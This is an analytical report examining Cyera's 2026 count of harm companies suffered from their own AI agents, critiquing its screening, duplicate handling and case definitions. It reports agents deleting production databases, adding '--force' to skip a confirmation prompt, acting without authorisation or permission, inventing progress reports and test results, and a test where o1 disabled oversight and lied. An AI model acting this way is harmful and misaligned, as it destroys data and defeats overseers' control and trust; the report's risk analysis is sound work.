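# Cyera's count of harm done to companies by their own AI agents

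## What Cyera reported, and when

The security company Cyera uses the term "agent-inflicted damage" for harm that an organisation suffers from an AI agent working within it, with no attacker involved. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or calling other software, as well as writing text. In May 2026, Cyera researchers Halamish and Tokarev published a count of such harm in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They began with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and kept 344 cases that concerned companies. By their count, an AI agent did harm directly in a company's live systems in 188 of these cases, with no attacker involved.

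A record is one entry or report in a source, such as a news story or a complaint on a software forum. A case is one event, which may have many records. Dividing 344 by 7,246 therefore gives the share of a mixed set of reports that passed the screening, not a failure rate for agents.

Halamish and Tokarev also sorted cases by the kind of harm. Their largest group, "real-world damage", holds 137 cases in which a system broke, money went missing or an agent acted in a user's name without authority. In 65 of these, an agent deleted a database, files, a code project's history or a company's cloud resources. One of the deletions is the case that opens the report, in which PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, lost its live database in April 2026. The rest of the group are outages, financial losses and hidden corruption, which is damage to data or code that nobody notices at the time, such as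 invented records or faked test results. Two smaller groups cover missing or broken access limits (59 cases) and the exposure of confidential data (22). The three groups add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188.

### Agents, permissions and live systems

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent adds a second program that picks out the commands in the language model's text, runs them and feeds the output back to the model. Eisner (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, an article on Cyera's website, dates this shift from answering to acting to 2024, and the arrival of systems that write, test and release code on their own to 2025 and 2026.

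Those last systems are coding agents, and they matter most for the 65 deletions. A coding agent writes, changes and runs code, often with access to a command line and to the places where a company stores its code. Claude Code and Cursor are well-known examples. They work in a loop. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to fix a small hotel's booking page that rejects 29 February as a date. The agent reads the files behind the page, finds the line that checks dates and rewrites it. It then runs the hotel's tests, which are small programs that try the page with sample dates. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again. It can repeat this without anyone watching until the tests pass or it gives up.

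Normally this happens in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, rather than in production, the live system that customers use. If the agent empties the bookings table in staging, the developer loses a few minutes refilling it with sample data. The same command, word for word, would delete the hotel's real reservations if the agent ran it in production.

Permissions are what an account or program is technically able to do in a system, whatever its instructions are, so they determine which systems an agent can reach. They are often attached to an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use those permissions. The system checks the token but not the task the agent was given. So if the hotel's agent finds a token for production in an old file, it can act in production, even though the developer asked for work in staging only. Sergey Zhitinsky, founder of the company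 Git in Sky, told a Russian news outlet that a ban existing only in the conversation with the model places no technical limit on anything.

Another barrier is a confirmation step, which pauses an action until a person approves it. It matters most before an irreversible action, one whose effect nobody can undo with the means at hand, such as a deletion without a backup. Eisner describes a small case from February 2025. A Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs for delivery, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that should have come first.

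Confirmation steps also vary in strength. Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they destroy anything, and many accept an extra word, often "--force", that skips the question. *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*, a post by MrsBotatoPotato, who writes as one of the team behind the count, describes an agent that added this word to get past a database program's question and then destroyed production tables. A confirmation step that the agent can answer or remove by itself gives little protection. According to Halamish and Tokarev, almost all of the 65 deletions involved a coding agent with access to a command line or a code repository, and no confirmation step before destructive commands.

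### A May report with an October news date

The report is dated 28 May 2026. *Agent-inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance*, a trade summary by NHI Mgmt Group dated 4 June, included the report's figures of 7,246, 344, 188 and 137. NHI stands for non-human identity, the trade's term for the accounts that software uses to log in.

Anyone who saw the numbers in October 2026 probably saw them in Russian news coverage, in RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* ("AI agents harmed companies in 188 cases without a break-in"), which credits the story to Gazeta.ru. Its figures all come from the May report and cover the same period, ending in May 2026. It includes no incidents from the summer. It adds commentary from Zhitinsky, including the proposal that an agent should gather data and draft a plan, a person should approve the plan, and a separate program should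 carry it out.

RIAMO also got one claim wrong. It says Cyera estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Halamish and Tokarev say only that this measure would have prevented most of the 65 deletions. Their statement about the 344 cases concerns all five of their recommended controls together. A company relying on RIAMO's version might introduce approvals alone and expect to have dealt with most of the problem.

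The trade summary and the Russian item both repeat Cyera's totals and include no independent count, so they add no evidence for those totals.

Cyera has published two English texts of the report with the same title, authors and date. One is a shorter, reworded version with a tighter argument. The longer text probably came first, because it uses the label "silent integrity failure" where the shorter one has "hidden integrity failure", and the summary of 4 June also has "silent". RIAMO, however, repeats claims about confirmation and prevention that appear only in the shorter text.

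Most of the figures match across the two texts, but the differences affect what the figures mean, most clearly for the 344. The shorter text describes these as cases "relevant to the enterprise", which could include incidents with an attacker. The longer text counts all 344 as agent-inflicted damage, which Cyera defines as having no attacker. On that reading, the difference between the 188 and the other 156 must be direct harm in production. MrsBotatoPotato also reads it this way, describing 344 cases of "real organizational harm", of which 188 "hit production". NHI Mgmt Group repeated the longer text's wording. A manager looking for the number of cases of harm without an attacker could therefore find either 188 or 344, depending on which page came up first.

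The two texts even differ on what caused the worst damage. The longer one lists as a key takeaway that "malicious threat actors caused the most harmful results". According to the shorter one, the most expensive incidents came from software doing what people had told it to do. The first statement contradicts the whole argument around it, most likely because a "not" is missing.

The two texts also give different advice. Only the shorter text has a numbered list of five controls, which Halamish and Tokarev say they ordered by how often each control's absence shows up in the data. They claim there, but not in the longer text, that the controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The longer text offers general guidance under headings such as authorisation, adoption and governance, without tying it to counts. It has more detail on individual events, including three separate bills of $47,000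 from agents stuck in loops, one of which made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a single weekend. The shorter text mentions only one $47,000 incident, in passing.

### What Cyera sells

Cyera was founded in 2021, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know About Cyera's Deal To Acquire Oasis Security*, and its original business is data security. *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its main product as a cloud platform that helps large companies find their most sensitive records and see what they contain, who can open them and whether they are stored securely.

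Cyera was selling protection against AI risks well before it published the count. Help Net Security's *Cyera launches AI Guardian to secure all types of AI systems* (2025) describes a product that combines an inventory of a company's AI systems with a monitor that responds to data risks as they arise. After the report, Cyera launched a successor for agents, Agent Guardian, on 3 August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference (Cyera, 2026). Agent Guardian lists the agents in a company's systems and the data each can reach, lets the company set rules for them, and blocks dangerous actions before they run. A companion product, Cyera Endpoint, applies the same rules to agents on employees' own machines, such as Claude Code and Cursor.

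Cyera announced $1.4 billion of new funding in 2026. The first $400 million, at a valuation of $9 billion, came in January and is the subject of Fortune's *Cyera CEO Yotam Segev on raising $400 million* (2026). On 10 June, thirteen days after the date on the report, Cyera announced another $600 million at a valuation of $12 billion. Goldman Sachs added $400 million in September, which Deutscher describes as an extension of the June round. That month Cyera also completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security, which maps the accounts that agents use to log in to a company's applications and flags those with overly broad permissions.

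### How far the interest reaches

Cyera therefore gains if companies come to see their own agents as a danger, and some of its recommendations match products it sells. The third of the five controls would move checks to the moment an agent acts. For this, Cyera names two kinds of product, both of which it sells: data security posture management, which finds sensitive data and checks how well it is protected, and data loss prevention, which stops data from leaving. Agent Guardian, which blocks actions before they run, also closely matches the third control. The second control, that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it works for, is close to Oasis's business.

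The first control, simple approval before deletions, transfers and similar actions, fits the sales pitch less well. Halamish and Tokarev give it the greatest weight, and they call the largest source of severe damage "the easiest to prevent". A company can often set up such approvals in the agent's own settings or with its cloud provider, as it can the spending limits in the fourth control. The emphasis on approvals therefore suggests that the report was not written purely to sell software.

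Cyera's commercial interest does not make any single event less real. Halamish and Tokarev cite The Guardian for PocketOS, and for several other cases they give the issue numbers of public complaints on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Those complaints are users' own accounts and may be mistaken, but Cyera did not write them.

Cyera's interest could affect choices that have no single right answer, such as which events concern companies, what counts as harm, and how much of an incident to blame on the agent. A second Cyera count shows how much room these choices leave. Twelve days after the report, Eisner wrote that the company's researchers had taken 500 incidents at random from the past three and a half years and found 219 that fitted the "Helpful Agent Problem", another Cyera name for damage by agents without an attacker. That is 44 per cent of the sample, against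 under 5 per cent of the records in the May report. The units and the period differ, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, and the 219 and the 188 should be kept separate. But the June count also included a wider range of events. One of its examples is a test that caused no company any loss, in which the research organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's model o1 could switch off its oversight and then lie about having done so.

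The claim of novelty calls for similar caution. In the longer text, Halamish and Tokarev write that nobody before them had formally recognised this kind of damage as its own category. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, from July, gives others more credit. It notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a "Rogue Agents" entry in its 2026 list of risks and includes incidents without an attacker, though Cyera regards these as marginal in a list built around attackers. Cyera also had a commercial interest in having named the problem, because it had a product to launch that addresses it.

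Neither text lists the 344 cases, so outsiders can check the events that Halamish and Tokarev name but not the totals. With a full list, they could settle much of this by applying their own definitions to each case.

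## Gathering and screening the incident records

Without a case list, readers can best judge the totals by the procedure behind them. Halamish and Tokarev describe it briefly. They collected public records, had a language model clean and sort them, and then reviewed the result by hand. They started with 7,246 records and ended with 344 cases, but they don't say how many records they dropped as duplicates, how many as irrelevant, and how many because nobody could confirm them.

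### Collecting the records

Halamish and Tokarev name two sources, the AI Incident Database and "OECD trackers". They describe the other sources only by type: AI-safety research, the security press, and online threads where practitioners discuss failures. They do not break the 7,246 down by source. Because the two named sources store events differently, it is unclear what the number counts.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Each report is one published item, usually a news article, and editors group all the reports they have about the same event under one incident. The loss of PocketOS's database, for example, is Incident 1469, which has three reports. One of them, Report 7311, is *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of an article from a cybersecurity news site.

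If both series of numbers run without large gaps, the database has about five reports for every incident. Downloading reports would then produce about five times as many records as downloading incidents. Halamish and Tokarev do not specify which they downloaded. In the longer text, they call the 7,246 "unique" records in one place and "raw data cases" in another. If all 7,246 were reports, at five per incident, they would cover only about 1,450 incidents, and the 344 cases would be nearly a quarter of those incidents instead of under 5 per cent of the records.

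The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to group news articles that seem to concern the same event into one entry, with a machine-written summary and a label. The label is "incident" if an AI system has led to harm, "hazard" if the event could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet, and "complementary information" if the entry is background, such as a survey or a policy response. Each entry carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

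The OECD also lists the PocketOS event, under the title *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The event could have entered Cyera's collection as two records, an incident and an OECD entry, or as four if Cyera took the three reports separately. Any newspaper stories Cyera collected directly would add more.

Some OECD entries do not describe an event. In May 2025 the security company SailPoint published a survey in which 80 per cent of firms said their AI agents had taken unintended actions. The OECD's monitor combined eight articles, most of them about this survey, into an entry titled *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* and labelled it an incident. The survey may well be informative, but the entry is not tied to a particular company, agent or date, so it cannot count as a case and a screen has to remove it.

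The OECD records *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* as a single incident, but the entry is based on 15 articles about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. That study documented nearly 700 cases. Counting the entry as one case would be wrong, so anyone screening it must either discard it or go back to the study and pick out the cases that concern companies.

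Some real events were not accidents in the ordinary sense. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) covers Project Vend, in which Anthropic had AI agents run vending machines in offices and newsrooms. Users talked the agents into giving away stock, causing losses of more than $1,000. The losses were real, but they happened during a deliberate trial and because people set out to trick the agents. A screening rule has to cover such cases in advance, or each reviewer will classify them differently.

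### Removing duplicates

Some duplicate records contain the same article, which software can detect by comparing the text. Others contain different articles about the same event. These are harder to detect because the software has to compare details such as the company, the date and the sum lost, which are often missing or wrong. The article in Report 7311 dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. It also places the deletion one day after an announcement on 23 April, which would make it Friday the 24th. A program that matched events by exact date could count this article and a correctly dated one as two events.

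Halamish and Tokarev say they "cross-checked references" but do not explain how they found duplicates. Readers can test the result on three $47,000 bills in their longer text, which they call separate incidents. The first came from a research pipeline built with LangChain, a toolkit for making agents. The second came from "a multi-agent system", and the third, with the 2.3 million calls, came from a program that added information to data.

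The LangChain story began as a post on Medium, a publishing site. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it from Medium to Tech Startups, a news site that retold it in November 2025. Four agents were working together on research. One asked another for clarification, the second answered with more instructions, and the first asked again. Neither could declare the conversation finished, so it went on for 11 days. Every message added to the bill because the team paid for each use of the language model.

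The story changed even in this first retelling. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentions only four LangChain agents, while the Tech Startups version gives them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company developing a platform for running such agents. The details match: four LangChain agents doing market research, an 11-day loop, and costs that rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. Cyera's first two descriptions both fit this system, since it was a LangChain research pipeline and a multi-agent system.

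Many retellings could have produced a second record of the same incident. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, republished a digest under a different byline but kept the phrases "we deployed" and "we observed", so a program that reads only the opening could mistake it for a second company's experience. Pan, a software engineer, opens an article with the same 11 days and $47,000. Pixelfield leaves out the names and gives the sums in pounds, with a total of about £40,000, so a search for "$47,000" would miss it.

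The 2.3 million calls come from a different story, told in a forum post, tianpan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance*. A single agent was filling in customer records with details from an outside company's database. When the database could not match a record, it returned an error code, which the agent treated as a reason to retry with slightly different search terms. The outside company charged for every attempt, and the bill was $47,312.40. Both the mechanism and the company that sent the bill differ from those in the 11-day loop. *Agent Cost Engineering*, a page from an online course, also lists the two stories separately and gives the $47,000 figure only for the loop.

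Cyera's three incidents are therefore most likely two. Halamish and Tokarev cite no source for any of them, so there may have been a second multi-agent loop with the same bill, but a retelling is a much simpler explanation. Matching incidents by amount would not have solved the problem, because it would have merged two different stories that both cost about $47,000 and missed the version in pounds.

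Neither story is well established, either. The weekly costs that ZenML reports for the LangChain loop add up to $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 of the bill unexplained, and ZenML warns that the account also promotes GetOnStack's product. The forum post gives no date, no company and only a first name, Luis. It first gives the loop's length as six hours, but later describes it as running from Friday to Sunday morning. The loop would have needed to make more than 100 calls a second over six hours, or about 16 a second over the longer period.

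The researchers described these three bills as separate, even though all three appeared in one sentence with the same amount. A single duplicate hardly changes a total of 344, but duplicates with different amounts, or no amount, would be harder to notice.

### Screening with a language model

Halamish and Tokarev screened the records with Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic. They used a series of prompts to have it clean the data, pick out cases of damage caused by agents and sort those cases into groups. They have not published the prompts or an error rate.

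Using a model for this job is reasonable, since one person spending five minutes on each of the 7,246 records would need about 600 hours. A model can also apply a long definition consistently to every record. But relevant cases are rare in the collection, so even a low error rate can seriously distort the count.

Suppose that 6,900 of the records are irrelevant, roughly the number left after subtracting the 344, and that the model wrongly keeps 1 per cent of them. That would produce 69 false cases, a fifth of 344. At an error rate of 2 per cent there would be 138, or two fifths. The final count would be correct only if the people reviewing it afterwards caught the false cases.

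The OECD monitor offers some evidence that software makes mistakes on this kind of material. It labels each article as well as the whole entry, and it labelled the eight articles in the SailPoint entry as four incidents, two hazards and two pieces of complementary information. Two outlets carried SailPoint's press release under the same headline. The software labelled one copy an incident, on the grounds that harm had occurred, and the other a hazard, on the grounds that none had. The explanation for the whole entry is a word-for-word copy of the one for a single article, so the entry's label may be based on that article alone.

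The OECD has a second entry for the same finding, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns*. This one is labelled a "hazard" on the ground that it describes no actual incident, although its title and summary both state that incidents took place. The entries show that a machine reading nearly the same text can give different answers about whether harm has already happened, which is a basic question for Cyera's count. They don't measure the accuracy of Opus 4.7, which worked from different instructions.

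A screen can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real case. To find these cases, reviewers would have to read a sample of the rejected records as well as the ones the model kept. If they read 300 rejected records at random and found no real case, they could be about 95 per cent confident that real cases made up no more than 1 per cent of all the rejected records. With 6,900 rejected records, up to 69 cases could still be missing. Halamish and Tokarev do not mention such a check, so their count could be too low as well as too high.

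### Verifying cases and reviewing them by hand

Halamish and Tokarev call all 344 cases "verified" but do not define the word. It could mean that they contacted the company, found a second source, or only read the original complaint and found it believable. They come closest to explaining it in their longer text, where they say they compared several sources to establish what happened and its root cause.

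Some of the cases they describe do not meet even that standard. In one, a GitHub user complained that Claude Code had set up a new project and billing arrangement on Google's cloud without permission. Halamish and Tokarev note that the exact trigger "remained unclear", so they had not found the root cause. For another complaint, number 22018, the longer text states that Claude Code went beyond what the user expected but does not describe what it did.

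The only example of silent integrity failure in that text is even weaker. Halamish and Tokarev take it from "a recently published report" on AI systems that hide their failures. They describe a "scenario" in which an agent invents progress reports to conceal that its work has gone wrong, and they name no company, product or date. The scenario may come from a real event, but readers can't tell from this description whether it does or whether it is the kind of study material that the screen should have removed.

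The manual review was the last chance to catch such problems. According to the longer text, the research team evaluated the model's output and made adjustments. The text does not specify how many people took part, whether they read every case, or how many cases they changed. The number of changes matters because throwing out 100 of the model's choices would mean that the screen was poor but the review worked, while throwing out only two could mean either that the screen was excellent or that the review was light.

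The count also has no measure of agreement between reviewers. To get one, two people label the same records independently, and a researcher compares their answers. The raw percentage of matching answers can mislead when relevant cases are rare. Two reviewers who each kept 5 per cent of the records at random would still agree on about 90 per cent of them, because both would reject nearly everything. Researchers therefore usually report a figure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A low figure would suggest that the definition was unclear, which more careful reading cannot fix.

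Neither text links to a dataset. Anyone can download the complete AI Incident Database, so an outsider could rebuild that part of the collection and screen it themselves, but they could not see where their choices differed from Cyera's.

### Events that never become records

Screening, however accurate, can only cover incidents that somebody made public. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data skews towards incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported", and that kinds of damage that leave no trace are "almost certainly undercounted".

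In their longer text, Halamish and Tokarev explain how incidents go unreported. An agent may copy a password into a log that few people read, and nobody notices. Or the company notices, changes the password the same day, and sees no reason to announce it. An agent may also give itself wider permissions than it should have, and an engineer quietly changes them back. Halamish and Tokarev expect the most under-reporting for data loss and poor access control, partly because their customers tell them that these problems are common. Nobody outside Cyera can check those conversations, and companies that talk to a security vendor may have more of these problems than most, or may just be more worried about them. The explanation is still plausible, because customers notice within minutes when a deleted database takes a service offline, while a leaked password causes no comparable disruption.

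Other events get far more attention than their size justifies. A nine-second deletion or an 11-day conversation between two machines makes a good story, and companies that sell a remedy have a reason to repeat it. GetOnStack, for example, was promoting a platform with built-in spending limits when it described its $47,000 loop. This attention makes an event more likely to enter the collection, and more likely to enter it twice.

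The count also depends on where people complain. All five GitHub complaints that Halamish and Tokarev cite by number are about Claude Code, whose users can report faults on a public page. An agent whose users report faults to a private support desk could do just as much damage and leave nothing for Cyera to collect. How often a product appears in the data is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it is compared with others.

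Comparisons between kinds of harm need the same caution. Cyera counts 65 deletions and 22 data exposures, a ratio of about three to one. If, to invent some rates, half of all deletions became public but only one exposure in fifty did, the true numbers would be 130 deletions and 1,100 exposures. Nobody knows the real rates. A company that divided its security budget according to Cyera's counts would be assuming that both kinds of harm become public equally often, which Halamish and Tokarev do not believe.

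## Deciding whether a case belongs in the count

Even if every incident became public, someone would have to decide which ones to count. Cyera's claim about the 188 cases combines four conditions: an AI agent acted, the agent was the company's own, no attacker was involved, and the agent's action harmed the company. The loss of PocketOS's database clearly meets all four. Several other cases that Halamish and Tokarev cite meet them only on a generous reading, and at least two don't meet them.

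### Four tests for a case

An agent has acted if an AI system did something with an effect outside the conversation, such as running a command, moving money or sending an email. Giving advice does not count as acting if a person then decides what to do with it. Acting and advising can be hard to tell apart. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had crashed because of inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. The crash passes this test if the agent made the change itself, but not if an engineer read the advice and made the change.

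An agent counts as the company's own if it was working for the company that suffered the harm, no matter who built the model. PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor on a model from Anthropic, but it was doing PocketOS's work. If a customer's shopping agent emptied a retailer's shelves with absurd orders, the case would not belong in the count, because the agent was working for the customer.

An attacker is someone who deliberately steers the agent towards harm, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Some people are hard to classify, such as the users who tricked Anthropic's vending-machine agents during a trial that invited such attempts.

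A case passes the harm test if the company lost something, such as data, money, confidentiality or a working service, and the agent's action caused the loss. An alarming action that somebody stopped in time fails the test, as does a loss with another cause.

Halamish and Tokarev state three of these conditions when they describe the 188 as cases in which autonomous systems "caused direct organizational harm without any external attacker involvement". They only imply the ownership condition, through their wider definition of agent-inflicted damage, which concerns AI systems "designed to improve organizational efficiency and productivity".

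The stated conditions are loose too. The wider definition covers "AI systems", not only agents, and includes harm done by "influencing workflows", which could include bad advice. The word "external" leaves unclear whether a case counts if an employee misused the agent on purpose. Most importantly, Halamish and Tokarev do not explain how they decided what caused the harm when a person had also made a mistake. Whether their best-known example of a service outage belongs in the count depends on the answer.

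### The AWS outage of December 2025

Halamish and Tokarev write that an AI agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, decided on its own to delete and recreate part of a production environment, and that this caused an outage of roughly 13 hours. They do not mention that Amazon disputes the cause.

The Financial Times reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up in which the service ran. That can be a sensible way to clear a fault in staging, but in production customers lose the service until the new environment works. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention,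 and called this and one other outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted the company about the interruption. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of the two in mainland China.

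A spokesperson told The Stack that the error involved an engineer who "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, so the company regards this as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

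These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did and Amazon describes the permissions that allowed it. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it describes the length of the outage only as "brief".

One way to sort out the causes is to remove them one at a time and ask whether the outage would still have happened, which lawyers call the "but for" test. Without Kiro, an engineer with the same role would have caused the outage only by deciding to delete a production environment by hand. Amazon is right that an engineer could have done that, but that doesn't mean the engineer would have, and deleting a live service is an unusual way for a person to start repairing it. With Kiro but without the excess permissions, the system would have rejected the agent's command to delete the environment,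 and Cost Explorer would have kept running.

The outage probably needed both the agent's decision and the broad role, so the newspaper's sources and Amazon can both be right, the sources about Kiro and Amazon about the role. Amazon goes too far only when it concludes that the cause was "not AI".

Its explanation of a broad role also accounts for why the deletion worked, but not why nobody stopped it. If Kiro asks for approval before every action by default, either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned off that default. The senior employee's remark suggests that Kiro never asked. If the engineer did read and approve this particular deletion, the event was closer to a person following bad advice, and it would less clearly pass the agent test.

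The "but for" test depends on a guess about what an engineer would have done, and outsiders have little to base that guess on, since AWS publishes a full account of only about one incident a year, according to The Stack. Too many things also count as causes under the test. The outage would not have happened if a second engineer had checked the change, or if Amazon had never built Cost Explorer, but nobody would blame the outage on the decision to build Cost Explorer.

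The test can even clear an agent that did the damage. Suppose the developer at the small hotel has mistaken production for staging and is about to empty the bookings table by hand, but the agent runs the same command five minutes earlier. The agent deleted the reservations, but by the test it made no difference, because the developer would have deleted them anyway.

A narrower test works better for a count: whether the agent took the step that directly produced the harm without a person ordering that step. By the newspaper's account, the agent at AWS did, so the outage belongs in the count. The entry should also record the broad role as a cause, because it calls for a different remedy than the agent's action does. The one new safeguard Amazon names, mandatory peer review for production access, addresses the role.

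Both accounts need some caution. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon had a reason to blame the role rather than the agent, because it sells Kiro to customers and, as Engadget reports, had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use among its own staff. Official explanations can also change. In a later dispute, according to Fortune (2026), an internal Amazon document about a "trend of incidents" first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff discussed it. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. A researcher working from public records will classify such an event differently depending on which version became public.

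It is also unclear whether this story should count as one case or two. Halamish and Tokarev describe at least two disruptions, linked to Kiro and to another Amazon agent, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but its spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon, so Amazon disputes only where it happened. Too little is public about that event for an outsider to apply the harm test to it.

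### Exposed records and leaked code

An agent at least took the harmful step at AWS, but there is no sign that one did in two of the data exposures that Halamish and Tokarev cite.

Cyera writes, "The Sears AI chatbot exposed 3.7 million customer records". Jeremiah Fowler, the security researcher who found the records, gives the first-hand account in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (2026). He describes three databases, with no password or encryption, that held customers' chats and phone calls with Samantha, the AI assistant of the American repair company Sears Home Services. The files dated from 2024 to 2026 and included names, home addresses and email addresses. Fowler alerted the parent company, Transformco, which closed off access the next day.

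Fowler counted 3.7 million files, made up of about 2.1 million chat transcripts, 1.4 million recorded calls with their transcripts, and 207,000 scheduling logs and recordings. One customer who chatted, phoned and booked a repair could account for several files, so the total is not a count of people.

Samantha helped customers schedule appointments, so it may well have been an agent. But it did not publish the files. They were open because somebody had stored them without protection. Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, calls this "a basic security failure". Halamish and Tokarev come close to saying the same thing later in their text, where they draw a lesson about misconfigured storage and access controls from the incident.

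The Sears case also shows a weakness in asking what would have happened "without the agent". Without a chatbot there would have been no chat transcripts to expose, so the chatbot counts as a cause simply because it existed. The test should instead remove a particular action by the agent, and here it is hard to find one that caused the exposure. The closest candidate is a recording fault, which made the exposed files more sensitive but did not expose them. When some customers did not hang up, the system kept recording for up to four hours, including conversations that had nothing to do with repairs.

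Fowler could not establish whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, how long they had been open, whether anyone else had found them, or how much data, if any, had been copied. These unknowns don't change the result, because the case already fails on the agent's action. A company that wants to prevent a repeat needs passwords on its databases, and limiting what its agents may do would not help.

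The leak of Claude Code's source code has a similar problem. Source code is the text that programmers write, and companies often keep it secret. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update and sent it to the public site where developers download software. The file pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. A developer named Chaofan Shou soon noticed, and within hours there were copies across GitHub. Fortune (2026) gives the size as about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

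Anthropic told both outlets that human error in packaging the release caused the leak. Halamish and Tokarev call it "just an agent acting faster than anyone could catch it", but they name no action by an agent and cite no source for one. In June their colleague Eisner said the same leak started with "a minor developer mistake". Cyera has published two explanations of the leak, and the case would belong in the count only if an agent caused it.

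Anthropic sells the agent in question, so like Amazon it would prefer to blame a person. An agent may have helped prepare the release. Without evidence of that, the case has a company, a real loss and no attacker, but no agent that acted. The event may have got through the screen only because the leaked product was an agent.

Halamish and Tokarev give only four or five examples of exposed data, including these two. The others fit better. In one, Claude Code printed secret keys on the screen despite instructions not to.

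### A trading agent that lost its money on purpose-built terms

Halamish and Tokarev list "an autonomous GPT-5 trading agent" that lost 62 per cent of its capital in 17 days. The details match Alpha Arena, a contest that the research company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, though they don't name the contest. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the dates as 18 October to 3 November, which is 17 days counting both ends. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost $6,267 of its $10,000, or just under 63 per cent. ForkLog reports a somewhat smaller loss, with $4,126 left.

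In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies, and they could borrow to make larger bets. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account. The model replied with a decision to buy, sell, hold or close a position, and the program carried it out without human approval. The models received only numbers, not news.

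GPT-5 was certainly acting as an agent for Nof1, and nobody attacked it. It used its permissions for the task it was given, but did the task badly. It is harder to decide whether the result counts as harm. Nof1 lost real money, but it had set that money aside to find out how the models would trade, and it wrote that it did not expect any of them to do well. Its founder told reporters that the conditions were deliberately hard, because language models handle long series of numbers badly.

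Cyera's definition fits the trading contest poorly because it covers systems that cause harm unintentionally and "in unexpected ways". A strict reader would treat the loss as the cost of an experiment and leave the case out. A looser reader could include it because the money was still lost, and a company trading its own reserves this way would have lost the same amount without learning anything from it. Both positions are defensible, but it would be a mistake to report the loss without mentioning the contest, as if it had happened in the ordinary course of business.

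Including GPT-5's loss also creates a consistency problem, because the same contest could add four cases to the count, one or none. According to Protos, Google's Gemini lost $5,671, Grok $4,531 and Claude $3,081, while the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, made small profits. If GPT-5's loss is a case of agent-inflicted damage, the other three losses are too, unless Halamish and Tokarev apply a minimum loss that they don't mention.

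### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Under service disruption, Halamish and Tokarev mention "robotaxi mass freezes stranding passengers", again without a place or date. The best match is in Wuhan, China, where cars from Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police said that a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 cars and that nobody was hurt, AP reported. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. According to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, one passenger said a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

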